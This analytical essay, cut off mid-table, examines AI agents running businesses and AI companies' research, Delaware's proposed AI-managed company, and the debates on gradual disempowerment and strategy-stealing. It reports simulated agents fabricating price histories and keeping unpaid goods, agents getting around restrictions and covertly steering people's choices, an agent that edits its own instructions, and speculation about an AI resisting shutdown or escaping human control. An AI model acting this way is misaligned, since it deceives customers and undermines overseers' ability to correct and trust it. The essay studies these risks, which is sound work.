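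technews reports that by the end of 2025 the best models could run a vending machine at a profit. Customers who set out to exploit one could still ruin it, though. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked a similar machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Like the advisers that flattered managers, the machine was too ready to agree.

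### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood and put a Claude agent called Luna in charge. Before Luna started, people made some of the biggest strategic decisions by choosing retail, picking the location and signing a three-year lease. They also gave Luna $100,000 and the goal of making a profit, as KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports.

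Luna decided nearly everything else, including the products, prices, opening hours and decor, according to blooloop. It chose to open a boutique selling art prints, books, candles and games. Andon Market's website reads "We believe in the analog" and lists Luna as the owner.

Luna has less authority than that title suggests. Fortune (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, one of Andon's founders, says its shops have no human decision-makers, but Moneywise reports that Andon's staff still approve significant purchases. Andon also employs the workers. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna claimed to make the strategic decisions, with people at Andon acting as a "board of advisers".

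An employee dismissed in August had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and someone had to remind it of the rules (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna then recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). In Fama and Jensen's terms, Luna initiated the decision, and people ratified and implemented it.

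The shop has lost money. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By September, the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. An SFGate reporter, quoted by Slashdot, found nobody else in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon and little worth buying. If the shop kept losing $8,000 a month, the remaining money would last until about the following spring, although the early spending probably included one-time costs.

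A human manager might also have lost money, since new shops often do. Andon did not give a person the same lease and budget for comparison. But one of Luna's worst problems was the choice of what to sell, which is a matter of strategy, and better stock-keeping would not help much if few people wanted the stock.

Andon's café in Stockholm had more trouble with daily operations. People told Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, to run a profitable and friendly café and work out the details itself. Mona obtained permits and found suppliers, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by May Mona had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 and sold $5,700 worth of goods. A member of Andon's staff suspected that Mona forgot old orders once they no longer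 fit in its working memory. Both businesses were still losing money in September, though Andon said that newer models were running them better.

### Letting AI choose the business

Andon went further in December 2026 with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI systems come up with their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. People still set the goal, but the AI chooses which market to enter, a decision Andon had made for Luna.

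Early results include eight businesses that together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503, while Santa Picked Up made four and lost $177. Many new businesses lose money at first, and these losses are small enough that one successful idea could outweigh them. An AI that can launch businesses this cheaply does not need to be good at picking successful ideas, as long as it closes the failures quickly. But these eight businesses don't yet give rivals a reason to fear AI's choice of markets.

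### Skyfall's AI chief executive

Skyfall announced in July 2026 that it would spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business and let its AI run the business. People set the target of doubling revenue within six months. The AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, while people would keep only legal and regulatory duties such as filing taxes, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). Other companies had already announced AI chief executives, but their human executives kept the major decisions. The Chinese games company NetDragon, for example, gave the title to a virtual executive called Tang Yu.

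By November, Skyfall had bought three businesses and put them under a network of AI agents called Steve. Monthly revenue at one had grown by 127.7 per cent. A second had stopped a five-year decline but was still 3 per cent below its level when Skyfall bought it. The third had been under Steve for only a week.

The first result is the best evidence so far that an AI can improve a real business, and it passed the original target early. But it covers one business, and revenue leaves out costs. A company can double its sales by spending more on advertising than the new customers are worth. Small businesses' revenue is also volatile. If a firm makes $4,000 a month, two new clients paying $2,500 each would more than double its revenue. Skyfall reports the growth over a quarter, but had run the business on Steve for "over two months", so some of the increase may have come before the AI took over.

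Steve's authority in November also looks narrower than in the July plan. Skyfall AI describes a system of rules that checks the type of each decision, its cost and its effect on customers. Depending on the result, Steve can act, act and notify the owner, ask for approval, or do nothing. An owner might let it refund up to $30 automatically and require approval for anything larger. The owner sets the goals and makes the most important decisions. This is close to the arrangement Drexler proposed, and Skyfall adopted it even though its business is to automate management.

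The owner's control could weaken over time because Steve follows rules it learned from experience as well as rules the owner wrote, and it can change its own code and instructions. Skyfall says these changes must stay within the owner's limits. An owner could check this by comparing the decisions that needed approval in the first month with those that need it a year later. If fewer decisions need approval and the owner never agreed to that, some authority has moved from the owner to Steve.

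Skyfall's published examples of what Steve learned are mostly operational. Steve tested different customer emails and kept the best. When two agents kept handing the same website update back and forth, Steve changed its instructions so that a coordinating agent would step in. Neither example shows whether Steve can choose a good market or recognise when to leave one. UNLEASH (2026) adds that a business worth less than $1 million has little organisation, so running one leaves out much of a chief executive's usual work, such as getting hundreds of people to understand a decision and act on it. Skyfall plans to spend another $2 million on five more startups, which would provide more cases but not larger ones.

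### Why strategy is hard to score

Csaszar and colleagues describe feedback on strategy as delayed and noisy. Suppose, for example, that an AI's strategies add 2 percentage points to a firm's annual profit growth, while luck typically moves growth by about 10 points up or down (one standard deviation). The firm would then grow faster than an otherwise identical firm run by people in only about 56 per cent of years. To make the AI's advantage twice as large as the typical gap that luck creates between the two groups' average growth, a researcher would need about 200 firms of each kind for a year, and the experiments above have only a handful.

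Strategic decisions are also rare. A grocery firm may consider leaving a city only once in five years. A simulation can supply more cases by running the same year many times, but its designers have to decide how customers and rivals respond, so a model may succeed by learning how the simulation works. Fable 5.2, by contrast, seems to have played worse because of what it knew about the test.

AI has improved much faster on tasks with answers that people can check. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures this progress with a "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task usually takes a person. The best time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*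 reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on largely software tasks. The time horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

A time horizon of 27 hours doesn't show that AI can already decide whether the grocery firm should leave a city. The time horizon measures how much work a task takes. An analyst might need about 27 hours, or just over three working days, to study the question, but the results of leaving may take three years to appear, however quickly someone does the analysis.

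Checking also makes a 50 per cent success rate far more useful. If a model writes a program four times and its attempts fail independently, at least one will work about 94 per cent of the time, and tests can show which one. If it writes four plans for the city and half of such plans are good, the firm has to choose without knowing which are good, and a random choice succeeds only half the time.

The same difference affects how developers train models. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can verify answers automatically. Developers can reward a model for millions of correct programs, but they can't wait three years to learn whether each business plan worked. Models may therefore improve more slowly at strategy than at coding. They could still improve a great deal, because METR also found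 progress on tasks that are hard to score, and better forecasts or financial analysis would help any strategist.

This uncertainty also applies to human strategists, since most boards can't show that their strategy is better than the one an AI would have chosen. AI's success at writing software may add to the fear of falling behind that Lohn describes, and boards may then delegate strategy to AI long before anyone has good evidence about whether AI or people do it better.

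### Planning towards a goal and choosing one

In all of the experiments with simulated or real businesses, people set the overall goal, usually to make money. They had to, because results can't be scored until someone has decided what counts as success. GPT-6 Astra's $15,515 is evidence that it can plan towards a larger bank balance, but it doesn't help decide whether a vending machine owner should prefer a larger balance to fair treatment of suppliers.

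The models did fill some gaps in the goals they received. Andon told them to make as much money as possible, and they decided for themselves how much deception was acceptable. With the same instruction and simulated market, one model invented price histories while another kept goods it had not paid for. This resembles the test of replacing a firm's AI to see whether the firm's goals change. It suggests that a firm's choice of model could affect how honestly it does business, though a few simulated years can't show how consistent these differences are.

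Luna's belief in "the analog" looks more like a purpose an AI chose for itself. But it may just be marketing, since a boutique needs a story to attract customers. To test this, Andon could tell Luna that a shelf of phone accessories would double the shop's sales. If Luna stocked them, profit would still be the real goal. If it refused and kept losing money, it would have put its own idea of the shop ahead of the goal people gave it.

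Seymour Cash set sales targets for another AI, so an AI can already set intermediate goals within a business. People still decided that the shop should make a profit, and could have changed that goal at any time. Skyfall could test whether its owner has kept the same power by telling Steve to stop maximising revenue and focus on keeping existing customers. The owner would still be choosing the goal if the prices, emails and advertising all changed within a few weeks, but would have only nominal control over it if Steve kept pursuing new sales.

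## Which decisions are now reserved for people?

A reserved decision is one that law or company policy requires a person to make. The owners of Andon Market and Skyfall's businesses chose to keep some decisions and could give them up at any time, so those decisions aren't reserved. The oldest relevant rule is in the US state of Delaware. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500.

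### Delaware's rule on boards

Under section 141 of Delaware's corporation law, a board of directors manages the company, or others manage it under the board's direction. Every director must be a natural person, which rules out AI systems and other companies.

The words "under the direction of" allow a great deal of delegation. Boards appoint officers, who handle execution and, as the Israeli minutes showed, much of the strategy. The section does not stop those officers from delegating that work to software, and Andon Labs let Luna run a shop without needing any new law.

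The board has to make a few decisions itself. It must approve a merger, a sale of nearly all the company's assets or a change to its certificate of incorporation before shareholders vote. A board can give many of its other powers to a committee, but only directors can sit on the committee. Directors also can't send someone else to vote in their place.

Delaware's courts also hold that a board may not abdicate its authority, but this rule is easy to satisfy. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a shareholder challenged a contract that promised a chief executive large payments if he concluded in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably. The state's Supreme Court let the contract stand because the board could still intervene if it was willing to pay. The court observed that a decision isn't abdication just because it limits later choices, as when a board that has decided to make bricks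 has less freedom to make bottles. The test is therefore whether directors still have the power to change course, and the cost of doing so mostly doesn't matter. A board that relied on an AI system would probably satisfy the rule even if the system had become very expensive to replace.

The courts have occasionally punished directors for approving something without thinking about it. In 1985 the same court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without studying the agreement. A year later, Delaware allowed companies to protect directors from paying damages for that kind of carelessness, and most large companies did.

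### A company that an AI must manage

Delaware is now considering a type of company with no board. In July 2025 the governor signed a resolution ordering officials to design a supervised trial for AI agents (listed in Office of the Governor of Delaware, *Legislative Advisory #20*, 2025). The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) described the trial's aim as testing such agents and their "application to corporate governance".

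The result is a draft bill dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). It creates a separate kind of entity, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), without changing the rule on corporate boards. An AI agent manages the AIC for a single owner, called the member. The member can be a person or an ordinary Delaware company, but not another AIC.

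| Decision | Delaware corporation | Proposed AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Running the business | Officers, under the board's direction | AI agent |
| Replacing whoever runs it | Board | Member, who must choose another AI agent |
| Paying out profits | Board | AI agent or member |
| Suing to enforce the company's rights | Board, usually through officers | Member |
| Changing the company's purpose | Board and shareholders | Member |
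| Closing the company | Usually board and shareholders | Member, or a court for good cause |

The bill's June text allows only the member to start a case to enforce the company's rights. Its main drafter, the lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, described a broader power when he told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file lawsuits.

The rule in the second row of the table is unusual because it reserves execution for AI. If an AIC loses its AI agent, the member has to run the business but must appoint a new agent within 30 days. If the member doesn't, a creditor or a state official can ask a court to close the company. The member can't contract out of this. Under the draft, an owner who would rather put a human manager in charge has to wind up the AIC and start a different kind of company.

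The draft comes closer to reserving goals for people than the corporation law does. It defines an AI agent as software that acts "to implement specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". A Delaware corporation can state its purpose as any lawful activity, but an AIC has to file a reasonably detailed description of its business. Only the member may change that description, and may do so at any time. If the AI acts outside it, a court can dissolve the company, and a member who knew or should have known it was doing so can be liable.

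But a statement of purpose limits what a business may do without defining success. Suppose the grocery firm forms an AIC "to deliver groceries in six cities". The AI would need an amendment to sell routing software, but not to close depots, pay out the year's profit or stop serving housebound customers. Even mentioning those customers in the statement might not help, because the company would be allowed to serve them but not obliged to. The choice between profit and growth would be in the AI's instructions and training. The member can change those too, but the draft does not require that a person set them.

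The draft also doesn't ensure that a person really makes the member's decisions. If the member is a company, a person has to represent it, but that person could follow an AI's advice every time. The draft doesn't stop an AIC from owning an ordinary company that owns another AIC, although officials would have to approve the second one. But an AIC without a member must close, and membership ends if the member dies or goes bankrupt.

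### What the owner owes

In return for protection from the AIC's debts, the member must keep enough money in it. Among other conditions, the AIC's assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and its cash must be at least that minimum. If the minimum were $100,000 and the AIC owed $400,000, it would need more than $500,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash. If the AI then lost money and the assets fell to $460,000, the member would have to add more than $40,000, and creditors could enforce this.

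As long as the company has this capital, the member is generally not liable for what the AI does. The exceptions are fraud, wilful lawbreaking and business outside the stated purpose. The last exception gives members a reason to monitor the AI, but also to describe the business as broadly as officials will accept. A broad description protects the member better and leaves more of the strategy to the AI.

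### The supervised trial

At first, AICs could exist only within a 30-month trial, and each test could last at most 24 months. Applicants have to be Delaware companies or similar entities, so an individual would need to form one first. A committee of ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice, would normally decide on each application within 30 days. It could exempt an applicant from a state rule only if the agency in charge of that rule agreed. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply, and banking is excluded.

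Each applicant must swear that it can shut down its AI agent. Before dealing with anyone, the AIC must disclose that it is part of a temporary test and that Delaware does not endorse it, and must explain where to complain. The Secretary of State could suspend a test immediately, and the company could appeal to the committee but not to a court.

The AI and the member both have to record every action they take, but companies' records would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Although the committee would have to publish a final report, outsiders couldn't check how often a member overruled the AI or changed a company's purpose, which is a weakness in a trial meant to produce evidence.

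### Delaware's reasons, and Congress's questions

Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, made the case for the plan in *Fortune* with John Nay, who runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project's work with industry. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a ban would fail and that a legal identity makes an AI agent's conduct traceable and gives injured parties someone to sue. They expect autonomous businesses to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, if they have no legal way to operate in the United States. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out the conflict of interest in a plan promoted by the official who would run it and the founder of the firm building it.

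Delaware also has money at stake. According to Spotlight Delaware, company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez called a new type of entity a "huge benefit" to that revenue. The trial itself would raise little. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so 20,000 of them would add only about 1 per cent to the $2 billion. The revenue would be significant only if AICs became permanent and popular, which Patibanda-Sanchez hopes will happen if the trial goes well.

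On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor asking for documents. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Comer wants details of safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and that he warned the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. The worry is that owners could take the profits and escape liability for harm. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, also thought the liability shield was too generous and poorly justified. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

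Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027, and it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes fees.

### Reserved decisions at AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI could hand over far more consequential decisions than a shop's. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety group Apollo Research, examines how far these companies have delegated their own research to AI agents. It distinguishes between delegating work, review and decision-making. Decision-making consists of setting the direction of research and authorising steps, such as releasing a model, that would be harmful or hard to reverse if they were wrong.

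According to the report's main text, people still set the overall direction and make the consequential decisions, including whether to pause a training run, as OpenAI did in 2026. They have handed over more of the work. Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its main codebase, and the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent between February and August 2026. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while people supervise and approve the result. The rise therefore does not by itself show that safety assessments and release decisions are passing to AI, as the report's summary suggests.

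The companies' promises for the future are much vaguer. Pistillo and colleagues find it unclear which decisions any company would reserve for people no matter how capable AI becomes. Anthropic told investors in November that it was considering human approval for "certain decisions", but did not say which.

The report proposes that a federal standards centre draw up common disclosures. Each company would list the decisions it reserves for people, explain how it ensures those people use their own judgement, and describe any case where an AI agent made a reserved decision anyway. Candidates for the list include approving an expensive training run, weakening the oversight of AI agents, and retiring a model. Companies would also report how much computing power agents can spend on experiments at their own discretion. This figure may be the most useful here, because it would show how much resource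 allocation had moved to AI even if the list of reserved decisions stayed the same.

If AI leads 26 per cent of the work on average, it might lead about a quarter of every project, or all of the work in a quarter of the projects. In the second case, some research would already run without much human direction, so the report asks companies to identify any line of research in which AI leads every task.

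A list is only as good as its enforcement, and AI agents have already got around restrictions that companies placed on them.

### Approval as a rubber stamp

A person can also make a reserved decision in name only. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which people's AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. The agents' influence depends on how often people would have chosen it anyway. If they would have done so half the time, the agents changed about 36 choices in every 100. At that rate, AI would still in effect be making many of the decisions reserved for people.

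People can't easily make up for this by checking the AI's work afterwards. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, people read about 50 records of AI activity a week, out of 50 million to 100 million by the report's estimate.

To check whether approvers catch bad proposals, the report suggests mixing deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and counting how many they reject. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays. This kind of test works best where there are many decisions. A screener might see hundreds of fake weapons in a year, but a company may authorise only a few large training runs. If executives caught four out of five planted flaws, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 per cent to nearly 100. They may also be more careful if they suspect a test.

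The method has another limit when the decision is about goals, because a planted flaw has to be something a competent person would recognise as a mistake. An AI's research plan could contain no mistakes and still favour faster products over safer ones, and an executive who never considered the alternative would approve it. The earlier test, in which directors rank their goals before seeing the AI's, would work better here.

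### Do the rules protect goals?

Very few of these rules reserve goal-setting for people. Delaware's corporation law reserves large formal acts, such as mergers, but doesn't require a board to discuss what its company is for. The proposed lists at AI companies cover actions that could do serious or lasting harm. That is a sensible way to prevent disasters, but it reserves final approval rather than the choice of direction. A company could keep every go/no-go decision with people and still let AI agents pick all the research that produced the options. The draft AIC law does reserve a company's purpose for its owner, but "purpose" there mostly means the company's line of business, which is closer to strategy than to a goal.

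Rules based on particular acts have the advantage that outsiders can check compliance. A court can establish whether a board voted on a merger much more easily than whether the directors chose their company's goals. But most of the decisions that add up to an emergent strategy never trigger these rules.

### Does rivalry wear the rules down?

States compete for companies. One Delaware state senator, quoted by Delaware News, said the trial would put Delaware "ahead of other states". Several states already recognise businesses governed by blockchain software. Delaware moved quickly to shield directors after the Trans Union case, which suggests that a state that depends on company fees will not keep a rule that companies strongly dislike.

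But owners have no reason to dislike a rule that lets them choose a company's purpose and close it, so a state would not attract them by taking those rights away. It would do better to reduce what owners must pay or disclose, such as the minimum capital and the warnings to customers. Competition between states therefore threatens the people who deal with AI-run companies more than it threatens owners' control. The exception would be if a founder wanted a company that no one could control and a state was willing to register one. Even then, suppliers might refuse to deal with a company that had no owner and no guaranteed capital.

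Among AI companies, competition puts pressure directly on the decisions people make. Pistillo and colleagues base their argument on Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the steps left at their original speed limit how much faster the whole process can get. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, including five when work stops for people to make decisions. If AI does the rest ten times as fast, the project takes 14.5 days, and the decisions account for about a third of it. If AI does the rest a hundred times as fast, the project takes about six days, and the decisions account for 84 per cent. A rival that didn't stop for human decisions would finish in about one day. Anthropic has reported that Claude's sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input.

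This example assumes that AI can speed up everything except the decisions. The report itself describes computing power as a limit on AI progress, and an experiment that needs 50 days on the available chips will take 50 days no matter who approves it. If half of the 100 days were chip time, the project would still take about 55 days with AI working a hundred times as fast, and the five days of decisions would take up 9 per cent of that. People could also make some of those decisions while the chips were busy. An idle Claude session wastes little computing power if other sessions are using the computers.

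The pressure should therefore be strongest on frequent, quick choices, such as which small experiment to run next, and weakest on the few that commit a company to months of computing. This roughly matches what has happened so far. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people contributed little except the direction. If companies published their lists of reserved decisions every year, outsiders could see whether people handed over the larger choices too. If one company dropped a decision from its list soon after a rival had stopped reserving it, that would be good evidence that competition was the cause.

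## Would a firm under human direction lose to one without it?

Suppose two grocery firms use equally capable AI to run everything. The first firm's directors can still change its goals, but nobody can change the second's. If the second firm steadily takes the first one's customers, human direction will disappear from the market even if most boards want to keep it. AI-risk researchers have argued about this kind of contest for years, and much of their disagreement is about whether human direction sets a firm back once or for as long as it competes.

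### The production web

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or AI system is the cause. In the main story, companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions, then let it manage their staff directly. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate so quickly that they trade mainly with each other, and they form a "production web" that needs nothing from other companies. They stop using ordinary banks because waiting for people to handle payments wastes time, so regulators lose the records they would need for an audit.

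Each company in the web roughly maximises production in its own industry. Its "concerned and overwhelmed" directors can't tell whether the company still serves people. Because goods are so cheap, it is hard to convince a court that the companies have harmed anyone. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

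Critch retells the story with different details, such as whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether the banks fall behind or automate themselves. The ending stays the same because competition keeps replacing whatever is slowest. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person hurries to rejoin them, so it can be easier to redirect the whole group than one member. Similarly, persuading a single grocery board to keep control of its goals would achieve little if a rival without such a board then took its customers.

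Critch doesn't estimate how much a company loses by consulting its directors, and his argument depends on that figure. His story also assumes that companies nearly always adopt the most efficient method available, but a large firm with loyal customers may be able to stay inefficient for years. In the discussion that followed, Critch estimated a chance of 10 per cent or more that something like this would happen this century, with two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology until people died out.

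### Should an automated chief executive check in?

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment, asked Critch why a company would maximise production at its shareholders' expense if its AI works for them. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading.

Critch replied that the board would have told the automated chief executive to stop checking in. In his scenario, it at first meets regularly with the directors, who correct its understanding of what they want. The directors notice that these meetings slow the company down, so they ask for fewer. The AI may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead because rival boards are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch cites antitrust law as one obstacle.

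Christiano considered such an AI plainly misaligned. In his view, the standard problems that alignment research is meant to prevent include an AI that keeps the directors happy with each decision while moving further from what they really want, and one that takes people's property and returns it only if they check every day.

They were partly using the word "alignment" differently. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1 (it is less than 10^−43). If each decision preserved 99.99 per cent of the board's intentions, and every error built on the last, almost nothing would be left of those intentions after a million decisions. If the errors didn't build on each other, the company would get about 100 of the million decisions wrong.

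Check-ins matter far more if errors build on each other. Suppose each check-in with the directors fully corrects the AI's course. With one check-in per 1,000 decisions, alignment would never fall below about 90 per cent. But a firm making a million decisions a week would need 1,000 check-ins a week, so it would have a strong reason to cut the check-ins.

Another participant suggested that the two men might have had different kinds of check-in in mind. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the AI is only slightly misaligned and the danger comes from rivals who skip check-ins, so rules that reduce the competitive pressure would help. If a check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training the AI, fixing the AI makes more sense.

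A board could also cancel its regular meetings and leave the AI one standing instruction, to call the directors before they lose the ability to change its goals. This would take almost none of their time until they were about to lose control. For Critch's story to continue past that point, the AI would have to fail to notice the danger or the directors would have to ignore the warning. The directors might well ignore it if they thought their rivals would continue regardless.

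Governments could stop all the rivals at once. One participant argued that aligned AI advisers would also warn political leaders, who already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. The participant said that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced about 40 per cent of the world's output, so a few governments could impose a slowdown and still stay ahead of smaller countries. Critch was less confident that they would do so in time.

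Critch also suggested that the parts of companies devoted to production would cooperate with each other better than people with many different values can. Christiano asked for an example. American and Chinese manufacturers might both grow faster if they shared their methods, but an American firm that gave its methods away would lose to one that sold them. Critch answered that two monopolies might still charge each other less if both gained. But two firms under human direction could make the same deal, so this doesn't explain why firms without human direction would win.

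### Two teams

In a 2025 discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a defender of the paper's argument imagined two teams, A and B, each made up of people and AI, with the people in charge at the start. A's people ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. B's people ask for the same thing, on the condition that they are sure to stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives. The defender predicted that A would survive but its people would no longer be in charge.

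Part of this prediction follows from logic. Every plan open to B is also open to A, so if the teams start out equal and their AI plans equally well, B can do no better than tie. But the model doesn't show how far behind B will be. If the condition rules out only plans that were bad anyway, the teams tie. The survival rule also eliminates a team that is behind by any amount, but in practice few grocery firms close because a rival is 0.1 per cent larger.

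A critic of the paper asked for two changes. First, if both teams can survive, the comparison should be about how much power B loses relative to A, and whether it keeps losing it. Second, B's people should aim for as much power as they can expect to get, rather than certainty of staying in charge, because certainty may require very large sacrifices. An AI aligned with them could then seek power in the same way as A's while deferring to them on how to use the resources in the long run. It would also have to keep them alive, but the critic thought this would be cheap, since feeding everyone in the world costs around 1 per cent of global output.

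Another participant compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One employs a person for $5,000 and five AI workers for the rest, while its rival employs ten AI workers. Investors would prefer the rival. This is a good argument that people will lose their jobs, but it doesn't show that they will lose control, because a person can set goals without doing the work. If the first company grew to 10,000 AI workers at $1,000 each, a director paid $5,000 would add only 0.05 per cent to its wage bill.

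### A one-in-six chance

The critic also calculated B's chances if nobody has solved alignment when the contest begins. Here, A and B are AI companies in a winner-take-all race. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months ahead of A to three months behind, so it starts with an even chance of winning. A doesn't care whether people keep control. B pauses for a month to work on safety, which the critic guesses gives it a 50 per cent chance of building an AI that keeps B's people in power.

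After the pause, B wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead. That covers two months of the six-month range:

chance that B wins and keeps control = 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

The unsolved alignment problem cuts B's chance of success from about 1/2 to about 1/6. In another sixth of cases, B wins the race but its people lose control anyway. A wins the remaining two-thirds.

The answer depends heavily on how close the race is. If either company could be up to a year ahead, a month's pause would leave B with a 23 per cent chance instead of 17. In the original race, a two-month pause would have to guarantee success to match a one-month pause that works half the time. If both companies could survive, B would only be a month behind.

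The critic assumed that B would pause only once. If every new generation of AI required another month-long pause, and B faced a new rival on the same terms each time, B would have a 1/36 chance of getting through two generations and a 1/216 chance of getting through three. The defender expected something closer to repeated pauses. They thought that proving an AI was aligned would remain very expensive, even if it was aligned, and that companies willing to launch without proof would win.

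The critic blamed the trouble in this race on B's failure to align its AI and A's indifference to keeping control. If A's people cared about keeping control, the two companies could at least try to agree on a pause. The critic therefore thought *Gradual Disempowerment* had described the danger badly, although such a race could still end with nobody in charge.

### Matching a rival's strategy

The critic's claim that B can seek power just as A does relies on an assumption discussed in Christiano (2019), *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something equally effective. The influence they gain has to be flexible, so that they can later use it for whatever they decide they want. Under this assumption, if people with aligned AI start with 99 per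 cent of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence.

The name comes from game theory. In a symmetric game where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use it too, and both players would be certain to win, which is impossible. The proof doesn't apply to an economy, which has many players who start with unequal positions. Christiano borrows only the intuition. B's AI can look for good plans using the same methods as A's, so it doesn't have to watch A's AI and copy it.

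Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Lukas Finnveden, in a comment on the essay, sorted most of them by cause. Some failures arise because certain goals are easier to pursue than others, either because people can check whether an AI or an institution is achieving them or because they are simple and so easier to unite around. Others arise because one side's loss isn't always the other's gain. A group that doesn't mind destruction can threaten it, and a small group can leave larger ones to keep everyone safe. Still others arise because people want to stay alive and sane, and to keep in touch with the rest of the world, as well as to have influence.

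For the grocery firms, the difficulty of checking some goals matters most. A firm that wants only profit can check its AI's work against the accounts every month. A firm that also wants to treat housebound customers well has no equally good measure of this, so it may need more people to supervise the same AI, which could put it at a lasting disadvantage.

The assumption doesn't have to be exactly true for human direction to survive, though some readers thought the long list of exceptions made it worthless. Survival depends on how much the exceptions disadvantage a firm under human direction, and for how long.

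### Can an AI defer to people and keep up?

Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, saw a "fundamental tension" in Christiano's approach. The AI is supposed to respect what its users want now, including their mistakes, while competing with AI that plans for the long run without that limit. An AI that defers to people may be unable to use a strategy too subtle for them to understand. For example, a rival's AI might buy up warehouse leases for a plan that will pay off in eight years. The grocery firm's directors, who see only the expense, might forbid their own AI to do the same.

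Christiano replied that people wouldn't give an AI such detailed orders. They would say something more like "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" of the company and its profits. An AI with those instructions could buy the leases. If it didn't know what its users ultimately wanted, it could get into a strong position first and ask them later.

Dai noted that Christiano had earlier described AI that followed much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. Dai suspected him of relying on narrow wishes to argue that the AI would be safe and on broad ones to argue that it could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow versions were for a stage of training, and that the AI people eventually used would be more capable. He added that whether people were "in control" had to depend on what they would judge on reflection, since the users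 of a very capable AI might not be able to tell.

That answer makes it easier for the AI to compete, but it weakens human direction. Dai worried that the AI might resist being shut down if it concluded that the directors, on reflection, would want it to keep running. Christiano allowed that it might be safer to make an AI always accept correction, even when people on reflection would prefer otherwise. The directors could then stop the AI whenever they liked, but they could also stop it from buying the leases.

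The directors may be able to approve a plan without understanding it. Dai distinguished between understanding the reasons for an action and judging it through a procedure, perhaps with help from other AI systems. An AI limited to plans that people can understand could not match a superhuman strategy, but an AI limited to plans that people can evaluate through such a procedure might. The directors would then depend on the AI assistants that evaluated the plan, and those assistants might miss the same flaws as the AI that proposed it.

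### One-time and lasting costs

A one-time cost leaves B a fixed distance behind A, while a lasting cost makes it fall further behind every year. If both firms grow continuously from the same starting size, then:

B's size relative to A's = (1 − one-time loss) × e^(−gap in yearly growth × years)

| What human direction costs B | B's size relative to A's after 10 years | After 50 years | B's share of the two firms' combined size after 50 years |
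|---|---|---|---|
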